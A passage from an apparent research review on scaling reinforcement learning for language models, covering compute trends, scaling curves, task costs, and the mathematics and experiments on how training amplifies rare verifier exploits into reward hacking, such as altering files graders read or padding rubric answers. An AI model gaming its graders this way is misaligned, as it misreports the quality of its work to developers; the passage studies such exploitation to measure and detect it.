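At least two developers say they have reached the third row. In July 2025, xAI's launch video for Grok 4 included a chart on which, by Ord's reading, reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining. In February 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, announced its coding model Composer 1.5. According to *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), the company scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further than for Composer 1 on the same pretrained model, and used more compute for post-training than for pretraining that model. These are company claims without published FLOP counts, and "post-training" can include more than reinforcement learning.

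The claims for Composer 2.5, from May 2026, are larger but harder to interpret. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's post-training and reinforcement learning at 85% of the model's total compute. If the other 15% is the pretraining of the base model, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute as the base model's original developer. But Build Fast with AI (2026) includes continued pretraining, in which the model keeps learning to predict text, in the 85%, so the share for reinforcement learning is lower by an unknown amount.

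Cursor had added such a stage in Composer 2, which started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. As Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor first continued pretraining on a mix of data that emphasized code, then ran large-scale reinforcement learning. Better text prediction after the first phase led to better results after the second. How far reinforcement learning moved the policy must therefore be measured from the model that this extra pretraining produced, not from Kimi K2.5 itself.

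Epoch's forecast has held up on timing so far, since xAI claimed parity within months, but its prediction of slower growth is still untested. Cursor's 20-fold increase between two releases a few months apart was far faster than fourfold growth a year, but Cursor was catching up from a smaller scale, and the forecast was about the largest runs. The companies behind those runs have published too little to show their growth rate. Cursor says it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute, which fits the pattern in the table.

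Other evidence of the shift is indirect. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, judged that spending on reinforcement learning was still generally small compared with pretraining. It later reported that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o. If that is right, post-training and reinforcement learning produced 18 months of gains in OpenAI's models without a new round of pretraining. SemiAnalysis also says OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining, so the next gains could come from that stage too. In Kantrowitz (2026), *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, the data supplier Scale AI says most of its current work is reinforcement learning. That is a vendor's account of its own business and doesn't measure compute.

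### What a longer run predictably buys

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a way to predict what a run of this size will achieve. They mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems with checkable answers, using up to 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Every 100 steps, they measured the model's pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems from the same dataset, with 16 attempts at each. Like the *DAPO* team, they used no KL penalty.

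They describe the pass rate R after C GPU-hours with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the comparisons that isolated efficiency, their best recipe, ScaleRL, had a B of about 2. For B = 2, the share of the possible gain is:

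| Compute spent | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| half of C_mid | 20% |
| C_mid | 50% |
| twice C_mid | 80% |
| four times C_mid | 94% |
| ten times C_mid | 99% |

The team fitted the curve to the early part of a run, leaving out about the first 1,500 GPU-hours, and extrapolated. In the largest test, a fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the pass rate at 100,000. The match was similar for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, when the team extrapolated from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. From three repeated runs of ScaleRL, the team estimated the uncertainty in the ceiling at about ±0.02.

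This predictability held only for stable recipes. Some settings became unstable beyond about 4,000 GPU-hours, and some that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings. Computing the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling of one baseline from 0.52 to 0.61, but made little difference once the other ScaleRL choices were in place. A developer who picks a recipe from short experiments can therefore pick the wrong one for a long run.

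The curve applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, where extra compute eventually brings almost no improvement. Larger models, longer answers and larger batches raised the highest pass rate that training could reach. Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. Allowing 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final pass rate.

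The vertical axis matters most for reward exploitation. It shows the pass rate on fresh problems, but the same kind of rule scores them as in training, so it can miss the same shortcuts. The formula also can't represent a decline in quality, because its value can't fall as compute grows, unlike the overoptimization curves of Gao and colleagues. Khatri and colleagues did test the models on AIME, where the gains were consistent with the curve. But in runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the pass rate on held-out training-type problems kept rising. The team doesn't attribute this to exploitation, and it may only be poor generalization, but it shows that one measure can rise smoothly and predictably while another has plateaued.

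### Ord's conversion rate

Ord is less optimistic about what this spending achieves. He compares reinforcement learning with inference, the compute that a finished model uses to answer a question, which a company can increase by letting the model reason longer. His conversion rate between the two comes from two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1. One plots AIME scores against reinforcement learning compute and the other against inference compute, both on logarithmic scales. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but each axis spans about a factor of 100.

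Over that span, more inference raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. More reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16 to 17 points for each tenfold increase. Since the second line is about half as steep, reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold steps for the same gain. Multiplying it by r is worth about as much as multiplying inference by √r:

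- 10 times more reinforcement learning ≈ 3 times more inference
- 10,000 times more reinforcement learning ≈ 100 times more inference

Ord found two pieces of evidence for his rule. In OpenAI's later chart for o3, the score rises from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute grows 10,000-fold, close to what the rule implies. Also, o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to perform equally well, which fits the tenfold difference in their reinforcement learning compute. He found the same threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5 on two benchmarks, but that gap supports the rule only if GPT-5 had ten times o3's reinforcement learning compute, and he had no figure for that.

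Ord then applies the rule to a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, for which OpenAI scaled up pretraining by about 100 times. By earlier estimates, that is equivalent to about 1,000 times more inference, so by his rule it would take a million times more reinforcement learning. The first millionfold increase was affordable because it started from almost nothing and, by his estimate, at most doubled the total cost of training. Another would multiply the total by about a million, because reinforcement learning now costs about as much as pretraining. In October 2025, Ord thought one more tenfold increase might bring another jump in reasoning ability, and that cheap scaling would end there.

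Some readers objected that training and inference compute aren't interchangeable. A model's performance levels off as it thinks for longer, and training can raise the level it reaches. So an older model might never match a newer one, however many tokens it used. Ord's own essay supports part of this objection, since he says that early reinforcement learning let models make productive use of chains of thought about 30 times longer. On that view, much of the benefit of training comes from making longer inference worthwhile.

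Epoch AI accepts that harder tasks tend to need more steps, and that the resulting inference cost, unlike training cost, doesn't shrink per user as a model gains users. But it argues that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls fast, so a task that is expensive today because it needs a long chain of reasoning may soon be cheap, even if the newest and hardest tasks always cost a lot.

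The ScaleRL results count against the millionfold extrapolation. Ord presumes that the straight lines in OpenAI's charts are the middle of an S-shaped curve. With B = 2, a run goes from 9% to 91% of its possible gain within a single tenfold increase in compute, far faster than on OpenAI's charts, and then nearly stops improving. The steepness and the ceiling depended on choices developers can change. Ord's rate fairly summarizes OpenAI's models in 2024 and 2025, but it isn't a constant that would hold over another millionfold increase in compute.

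If his rate is even roughly right, exploitation matters more as budgets grow. When a tenfold increase brings only a modest real gain, a run may not be worth its cost if part of the measured gain comes from shortcuts. The companies still seem to expect a return, since Cursor kept scaling after reinforcement learning had become the larger cost.

### The price of a task

Much of that cost depends on the individual tasks. Most of Barber and Denain's interviewees who gave a price said a task costs $200 to $2,000 to build. Complex software tasks occasionally cost $20,000. The environment can cost extra. A simple replica of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a product like Slack at about $300,000. A replica can serve hundreds of tasks, so the $300,000 copy would add about $1,000 per task if 300 tasks shared it.

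Training on a task costs more than building it. Mechanize, a startup that builds environments for AI companies, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 of compute on each task during reinforcement learning. The estimate favours Mechanize's business, since it makes expensive, well-built tasks seem worth buying, and the true figure surely varies a great deal between models and kinds of task. It is also very high compared with earlier runs. The whole R1-Zero run cost about $202,000, which would cover only 84 tasks at that rate. Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 GPU-hours to train on about 52,000 math problems, or about two GPU-hours per problem, which cost a few dollars. Part of the difference comes from the tasks themselves, because a coding agent may work through many steps before its grader returns a score, and developers run many attempts.

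If the $2,400 figure is accurate, the compute used to train on a task costs 12 times the price of a $200 task and 1.2 times the price of a $2,000 task. Suppose a company trains on 10,000 tasks that cost $500 each, and one in ten has a grader that a model can fool. The company spends $500,000 buying the flawed tasks and $2.4 million training on them. Spending another $500 on every task to find and repair the flaws would cost $5 million, which is more than the $2.9 million wasted. In this example, avoiding that waste would, on its own, justify spending up to $290 more per task.

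But a flawed task can do more harm than one that teaches the model nothing, because it can reinforce a shortcut that also affects the model's work on other tasks. Barber and Denain mention only the wasted compute, and few companies have published enough about how they vet tasks for anyone to estimate this wider effect.

Spending on environments remains small next to spending on compute. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, according to a September 2025 report in The Information that Barber and Denain cite. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2026 at about $19 billion, roughly double the 2025 figure. The comparison is rough because the companies differ in size, but it suggests that developers could spend much more on each task before tasks cost more than compute. People who build environments say the harder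 problem is managing a growing number of task builders and checking their work well enough to maintain quality.

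## Does more compute carry a model further from its base?

Extra compute allows more updates, more rollouts and harder tasks, all of which can move a policy away from its base model. "Further" can mean that the policy has a larger KL divergence from the base, or that it starts to routinely produce outputs the base almost never produced, such as an exploit that used to appear once in 10,000 attempts. One of these changes often happens without the other.

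### Nats and behaviour

KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a rollout, and it can stay small while behaviour changes a great deal. Suppose a policy always does something that its base model did once in 10,000 rollouts, and nothing else about its outputs changes. The divergence is ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats. Over a rollout of 4,000 tokens, that averages about 0.002 nats per token.

Harmless changes can produce much more divergence. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a model, is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token. If a policy's rollouts are 10,000 tokens long and have a perplexity of 1.20 under the policy and 1.25 under the base model, the divergence is 10,000 × ln(1.25/1.20), or about 408 nats, most of which could come from changes in phrasing.

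A brief search found no RLVR run with a published KL divergence from its base model in nats, though developers could calculate it from their own rollouts. The evidence on distance therefore comes from theory and from comparisons of the problems each model can solve.

### What a pass/fail reward multiplies

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of the rule for the best policy under a KL penalty. Call that policy "tilted":

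tilted(y) = base(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ base(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms and solving for ln base(y) gives

ln base(y) = ln tilted(y) + ln Z − r(y)/β

Substituting this into the KL divergence of any policy from the base model gives

KL(policy ‖ base) = KL(policy ‖ tilted) − ln Z + E[r]/β

In the training objective, E[r] − β · KL(policy ‖ base), the reward terms cancel:

J = β · ln Z − β · KL(policy ‖ tilted)

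The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the policy equals the tilted distribution, so the tilted distribution is the only optimal policy.

With a pass/fail verifier, r is 1 or 0. Before rescaling, training multiplies the probability of each passing output by exp(1/β) and leaves the probability of each failing output unchanged. Rescaling doesn't affect the ratio between passes and fails, so the odds of passing are multiplied by the same factor. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026), a study of image models, derives the same rule and also shows that no output can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the base model.

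Two hypothetical tasks show what this implies. On the hard task, the base model never solves the task honestly but exploits the verifier once in 10,000 tries. On the easier task, it exploits the verifier just as often but solves the task honestly 30% of the time.

| 1/β | Factor on the odds of passing | Hard task: rollouts that exploit | Easier task: rollouts that pass | Easier task: share of passes that exploit |
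|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 1 | 0.01% | 30% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 148 | 1.5% | 98% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 69% | 99.99% | 0.03% |

For the hard task at 1/β = 10, the odds of the exploit are 22,026 × 0.0001, or about 2.2 to 1, so it appears in 69% of rollouts. That share rises from 10% at 1/β = 7 to 94% at 12. On the easier task, honest solutions gain weight by the same factor as the exploit and soon take up nearly all the probability, so the exploit never exceeds 0.03% of rollouts.

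The share of final passes that are exploits depends on how common the exploit is in the base model relative to honest success. If the base model found the exploit once in 10,000 tries and solved the task honestly 1% of the time, about 1% of the final passes would be exploits. If it solved the task honestly only once in 10,000 tries, half would be.

Longer training also matters because, with a moving KL reference, each extra round raises the effective 1/β. But even at a fixed 1/β, using new compute to add tasks at the edge of the model's ability increases the exploit's share of passing attempts. If the formula holds, using it to train longer on tasks the model already solves a third of the time would not increase that share unless 1/β also rose.

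### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the optimum and assumes that training reaches it. Dymetman points out that without a KL penalty, all policies that always pass get the same reward. A policy that gives the same correct answer every time scores 1, and so does one that keeps the base model's full variety of correct answers. By the same reasoning, a policy that passes only through an exploit also scores 1.

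In theory, the optimal model under a very small penalty is the base model restricted to its passing outputs, with their relative odds unchanged. But a neural network may be unable to represent that distribution exactly, and Dymetman argues that lowering β, the penalty's weight, then pushes training toward a few passing outputs.

He illustrates this with five possible outputs, three of which pass, and compares two imperfect policies. One passes 93% of the time and stays close to the base model's mix of passing outputs. The other passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output, which the base model produced 18% of the time. With his numbers, the objective favours the concentrated policy once 1/β exceeds about 16. If the favoured output were an exploit, the low ceiling in the easier task would no longer hold. This toy calculation doesn't show how often large models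 concentrate on exploits.

Bhatnagar tested the formula on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a model that generates images from text, and a version of it that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty. The formula predicts that the odds of a correct image rise by the same factor for every prompt. On average they rose about sixfold, but sampling noise couldn't explain 69% of the variation between prompts. Prompts on which the base model was weak gained more than the formula predicts. With a single common factor, the trained model should have been right 61.5% of the time, but it was right 68.0% of the time. Based on simulations, Bhatnagar attributes a little of that gap to the way he estimated the factor.

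He gives three reasons to expect a mismatch. The penalty in that run applied to each step of image generation instead of the finished image, the training reward was a graded score, and training stopped before the optimum. The results cover correct images, so they don't show whether exploits on hard tasks would also exceed what the formula predicts.

### Finding a rare exploit

Training can reinforce only what the policy samples. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems it almost never solved. Reward raised the solve rate on a problem only after the model had sampled a success on it. Likewise, a model must sample an exploit by chance before training can make it common.

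If an output has probability s, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent rollouts is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For an exploit with a probability of one in a million:

| Rollouts | Chance of at least one exploit |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |

Large runs go far beyond this table. The estimate of 2 trillion tokens that Epoch AI reported for DeepSeek-R1 implies about 500 million rollouts. The GPU-hours that DeepSeek disclosed suggest about a fifth as many, and the rollouts may also have been longer. According to Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the first R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem. Both corrections leave about 33 million rollouts, in which a one-in-a-million exploit would still appear about 33 times.

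More compute should uncover exploits that work on many tasks sooner than ones that work on only one. Suppose those 33 million rollouts cover 50,000 tasks, or about 670 per task. An exploit that depends on a quirk of one task then has less than a 0.1% chance of appearing there. A trick that works on every task, such as altering a file that all the graders read, would turn up in dozens of rollouts, and each of them would reinforce the same habit.

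GRPO also gives a lone success a large update. It subtracts the average score of a prompt's rollouts from each score and divides by their standard deviation. If half of 64 rollouts pass, each pass gets a standardized score of 1. If only one passes, its standardized score is about 7.9. So on a task that the policy can't solve honestly, a single exploit gets nearly eight times the weight of an ordinary success on a task where half the rollouts pass.

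The probability of an exploit can also change during training. If an exploit takes two moves, and the base model makes each independently once in 1,000 rollouts, it makes both once in a million. If another task rewards the first move by itself and training makes it routine, both will appear together about once in 1,000 rollouts. An estimate based on the base model can therefore be too low.

Testing the base model beforehand can also miss exploits that become common after training. If 10,000 samples contain no exploit, the true rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. But on a task with no honest solution, a rate of 0.03% would become 87% at 1/β = 10.

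### Do trained models solve what their bases cannot?

Researchers disagree about how far RLVR can take a model past what its base could already do. They mostly study correct answers, but the question matters for exploits too. If training mainly amplifies what the base model can produce, developers can look for many of the likely exploits before training starts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, code and questions about images. They used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points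 ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

In the paper's own training experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. In a test on only two problems, answers written by a trained model were among the more probable ones under the base model, as measured by perplexity. With a KL penalty (coefficient 0.001), pass@1 was about the same as without it but pass@128 was much lower, so the penalty didn't preserve the range of solvable problems.

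Given many attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by luck, through a wrong argument. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid argument for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. This suggests that luck alone explains few of the successes on the problems they read.

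At much larger k, lucky guesses become a concern again, at least for AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. If one attempt in ten ended in a random guess, there would be a 56% chance that at least one of 8,192 attempts hit the right answer by luck. A model whose guesses vary more would then seem able to solve more problems.

The main challenge to Yue and colleagues came from Nvidia's ProRL (2025), which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for unusually long and reported that prolonged training enlarges the set of problems a model can solve. ProRL used a KL penalty to keep the policy close to a reference model, but periodically reset that reference, so the policy could keep moving away from its original base.

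Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested two released ProRL models, and four of the team had also worked on ProRL. They gave each model and its base up to 16,384 attempts per question and counted who solved what. For the newer ProRL model, the result over 3,404 questions was:

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models solved it | 2,388 |
| Only the trained model solved it | 48 |
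| Only the base model solved it | 175 |
| Neither solved it | 793 |

The 48 gains suggest that training can produce solutions that thousands of base samples miss. Thirty-nine were outside mathematics, and on some puzzle tasks the older ProRL model kept its lead at every number of attempts tested. More often, training made rare successes common. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL was right 96% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts. Losses exceeded gains for every model in the team's main comparison. Some gains were also temporary. On two benchmarks, coverage rose partway through training but ended below where it began.

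Yang compared 20 released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to their base models. He split each gain into three parts: finishing before the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the base model had finished eight times and got wrong every time. The third part, minus the reverse cases, never exceeded 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and mathematics sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, about five held up when he resampled them or read the solutions. The 20 models included the newer ProRL model, whose whole gain on physics, at the token limit used in its training, came from finishing in time. Eight failed attempts is a low bar for calling a problem unsolved, so the small third part is stronger evidence than it would be under a stricter test. But Yang doesn't count a problem as newly solved if the base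 model ran out of tokens on any attempt, so his method would miss a new ability to complete very long derivations.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) helps explain the losses. It proves that, under certain conditions, any update that raises pass@1 lowers the chance of success on at least one prompt. Roughly, different strategies must work best on different prompts, so that favouring one takes probability from another. If one strategy is better on every prompt, the conflict disappears. The theorem therefore describes a tradeoff between strategies and doesn't set a limit on what longer training can discover.

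By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a curriculum can take a model beyond its base by ordering tasks so that earlier ones prepare it for later ones. This is plausible because, as in the two-move exploit above, success on an easier task can raise the probability of an output from one in a million to one in 1,000.

*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) attributes part of the limit to the usual KL penalty, which discourages outputs that the base model almost never produces. It proposes a method that uses the reversed divergence, KL(base ‖ policy). If a policy spends half its rollouts on an output with a base probability of one in a million, the usual divergence is 6.2 nats and the reversed one is 0.7. The reversed divergence therefore reduces the penalty for unfamiliar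 correct solutions and unfamiliar exploits by the same amount.

For models of this size, the published comparisons favour Yue and colleagues. Most of the gain is in reliability, and the range of problems a model can solve grows only slightly and unevenly. Companies now train larger models with far more compute, on longer tasks with tools, and nobody has published a comparable test of those runs. Even if the pattern holds there, it offers limited reassurance about exploitation. Large code datasets include examples of special-cased tests and suppressed errors, so a base model trained on them can already produce many exploits.

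### One trained sample against many base samples

Bhatnagar studied how many samples from a base model it takes to match one from its trained version. The training reward came from GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check an image against its prompt. He wrote 398 new prompts in the same style. A single image from the base model was correct for 41.2% of them, compared with 68.0% for the trained model.

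The base model matched the trained one when it generated about 7.5 images per prompt and a perfect picker with access to the judges' verdicts chose among them. With 16 images per prompt, the base model reached 75.6% using the same picker.

This selection moves the output distribution only a short way. The best-of-n formula from the overoptimization experiments, ln N − (N − 1)/N, is an upper bound on the shift for any model and prompt, a result Bhatnagar credits to Beirami and colleagues. With N = 16, a shift of at most about 1.8 nats per prompt raised the share of correct images from 41% to 76%.

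Within the same limit on KL divergence from the base model, a policy can produce one rare output much more often than best-of-16 can. On the hard task with the one-in-10,000 exploit, best-of-16 selecting by the pass/fail test would return the exploit about 0.16% of the time, since it can't make any output more than 16 times as likely. A policy that used all 1.8 nats to make the exploit more likely would use it in about 26% of rollouts.

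Sampling more didn't always replace training. On prompts that specify a position, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza, people found a correct image among eight from the base model for 52% of prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92%. Given up to 128 tries, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the base model didn't, and the base model solved 3 that the trained model didn't. With 1,024 tries, the base model solved 10 of those 20. The other 10 may be beyond its practical reach, but the automatic judges miss some correct images, so the number it can't solve could be smaller.

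The size of the trained model's lead depended on who judged the images. Bhatnagar had a practical picker, a model that reads images and text, choose one of 16 base images, and compared its choice with one trained image on the same prompts:

| Judge | Lead of the trained model (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| People | 5.5 |
| Detector-based judge, similar to the training reward | 10.8 |
| Vision-language judge, similar to the picker | −0.5 |

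Each judge favoured images that had been optimized against a system similar to it. The detector-based judge accepted 90% of the trained model's correct images but only 79% of the correct images picked from the base model. The vision-language judge accepted 35% of the wrong images picked from the base model but only 19% of the trained model's wrong images.

If the reference score resembles the training verifier, some exploitation could likewise look like improvement. Bhatnagar recommends human checks or a judge of a different kind from both the reward and the picker.

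### How little one rollout teaches

Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives a reason to expect reinforcement learning to select among existing abilities more than it builds new ones. A pass/fail result carries at most one bit of information, and reaches that maximum only when the chance of passing is 50%. If a rollout takes more than 10,000 tokens, each token therefore supplies less than 1/10,000 of a bit. Ord estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits late in pretraining. For tasks that take a million tokens, he estimates that the gap in information per token is around a factor of a million.

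By that reckoning, even the high estimate of 500 million rollouts for R1 would have delivered at most 500 million bits, or about 63 megabytes. Ord therefore suspects that reinforcement learning deepens a model's ability on the tasks it covers but brings less of the broad, unplanned improvement that came with more pretraining.

He cautions that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that actual learning may fall short of them in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Graded rewards can also carry more than one bit, and some bits are more useful than others. For example, knowing whether a program works may be more useful than predicting the next word of a forum comment.

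The low ceiling on how much information pass/fail results carry does little to prevent exploitation. A model would need an enormous number of these results to learn a new branch of mathematics. But settling on an exploit it already produces once in 10,000 tries means singling out one option in 10,000, which takes about 13 bits. A single pass provides that much information if the model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing.

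## Does exploitation grow as training continues?

A policy can learn an exploit from very few rewarded rollouts, but the exploit may not spread over a long run. Researchers track this by comparing the proxy reward with a reference score at regular checkpoints. Under a flawed verifier, exploitation has usually grown for a while, though it levelled off in some runs and barely appeared in a few.

### New credit that better judges reject

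In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI tracked exploitation through training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, to answer open-ended medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A language model judged which criteria an answer met, and the reward was their share of the total weight.

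Separate training runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Both were compared with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The weak verifier agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong verifier agreed on 92% of both. The panel members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another on comparable benchmarks.

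The exploitation rate covers only what the policy has just learned. Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training verifier credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. They then calculated how much of that new credit all three panel judges rejected:

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all new credits)

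If the verifier newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and all three judges reject 60 of them, the rate is 60%. The measure probably understates the true share, because a criterion isn't counted if even one judge accepts it.

| Training verifier | Field | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medical | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medical | 15–21%, no upward trend |
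| Strong | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then flattened. The exploitation rate also stopped rising but stayed high. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise of about 25 points on the medical questions.

The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy exploits no more criteria at each checkpoint. When genuine improvements run out, exploits make up more of the remaining new credit. A borderline criterion that gains credit, loses it and gains it again also counts as new both times. Interpreting the rate therefore requires a separate measure of quality.

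Mahmoud and colleagues used HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Under the weak verifier, the policy's score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing 25% of its gain. Under the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that, ending at 0.316.

This is mild overoptimization. The figures imply a starting score of about 0.23, so the policy remained better than its base model on this benchmark even as it declined. The score also fell more slowly than Gao and colleagues' law would suggest. If distance from the base model had grown in proportion to the number of steps, as it did in their runs without a KL penalty, the policy would have kept only 43% of its peak gain at step 450, but it kept 75%. The Scale AI runs used a KL penalty, which may explain part of the difference.

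The kinds of error hardly changed during training. In about a third of the cases where a verifier wrongly gave credit, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. In another fifth, the answer was on the right topic but didn't meet the criterion. The weak verifier wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same. Longer training mostly increased how often the policy exploited weaknesses that it could exploit from the start.

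The strong verifier's results look worse without the rubric. On the medical run, three judges who saw the rubric preferred the trained model to its base on 86% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the base on 78% and found the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only about 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. HealthBench has a milder form of the same imbalance, so its steady score under the strong verifier is weaker evidence of quality than it seems.

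Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that doesn't need the panel. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, collect its answers, and measure how much less probable those answers are when the rubric is absent. As the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it, this difference shrinks and the signal rises. In all four main runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward kept rising until about the end. The signal can't detect flaws in the rubric, because it measures progress toward meeting it. The team ran each configuration only once, so the exact steps and percentages may vary between runs.

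### Training against an exact reference

A panel of language models can miss the same errors as the verifier it checks. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* by choosing a task whose correct answers can be computed. In this task, software gates allow or block an AI agent's actions using rules about ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target. The policy, Qwen3-4B, had to explain each decision by citing the features responsible.

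The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can check every explanation by fixing the cited features, varying all the others and testing whether the decision ever changes. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features that determines the decision but would no longer do so if any one of them were removed. The exact reward is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited features that belong to such a reason) and recall (the share of one such reason that the explanation covers), minus penalties for excess length or a wrong decision.

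The researchers then trained the same model against flawed versions of this check. The "sufficiency" verifier rewarded an explanation if the cited features were enough to settle the decision, but did not penalize extra ones. Suppose three features determine a decision and an explanation cites those three plus five others. The sufficiency verifier gives it full marks, but its exact score is about 0.55 (2 × 0.375 × 1 / 1.375), because its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1.

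After 150 steps of eight rollouts each, the sufficiency verifier's score on 96 held-out cases was 0.940, but the exact score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to cite 7.5 features per explanation, up from about 6. In two runs trained with the exact reward, the exact score instead rose to 0.838 and 0.905.

The other verifiers failed in different ways. The table gives one run for each:

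| Training verifier | Its own score at the end of training | Exact score on held-out cases (0.731 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.932 | 0.838 |
| Language model that reads the citations | 1.000 | 0.865 |
| Exact, but with one rule missing | 0.619 | 0.875 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.814 | 0.821 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.515 | 0.678 |
| Random errors on 30% of features | 0.456 | 0.641 |
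| Checks only the decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Recall only | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency only | 1.000 | 0.667 |

The verifier that checked only the decision had little effect because almost every rollout passed. In 137 of the 150 steps, all eight scores were equal, so there was no update. Heavy random noise lowered the exact score as much as the sufficiency verifier did, but this was a severe test, since flipping each of ten features with 15% probability corrupts about 80% of rollouts. The noisy verifier's score was also low, so a developer would see that something was wrong. The sufficiency and recall verifiers gave near-perfect scores while the explanations got worse.

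Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier optimistic if it scores outputs above their true quality on average, and pessimistic if it scores them below. They also measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. When the same amount of this ranking error reached the policy, the loss in true reward was 2.3 times as large with optimistic verifiers as with pessimistic ones.

They repeated the experiment in different software with two models. The sufficiency verifier lowered the exact score relative to the exact-reward control in all ten runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven. But the gap was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. Optimistic verifiers again did more harm, with a ratio of 3.2, but the uncertainty interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5. The direction of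 these effects is therefore much better established than their size.

### Why wrongly accepted answers do the damage

Random mistakes and repeatable mistakes affect training differently. Suppose a verifier rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 10% of incorrect ones, at random. A correct answer earns 0.8 on average and an incorrect one 0.1. The difference is 0.7 instead of 1, so training still favours correct answers but receives a weaker signal. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, gives the general formula, in which random errors multiply the signal by

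J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate)

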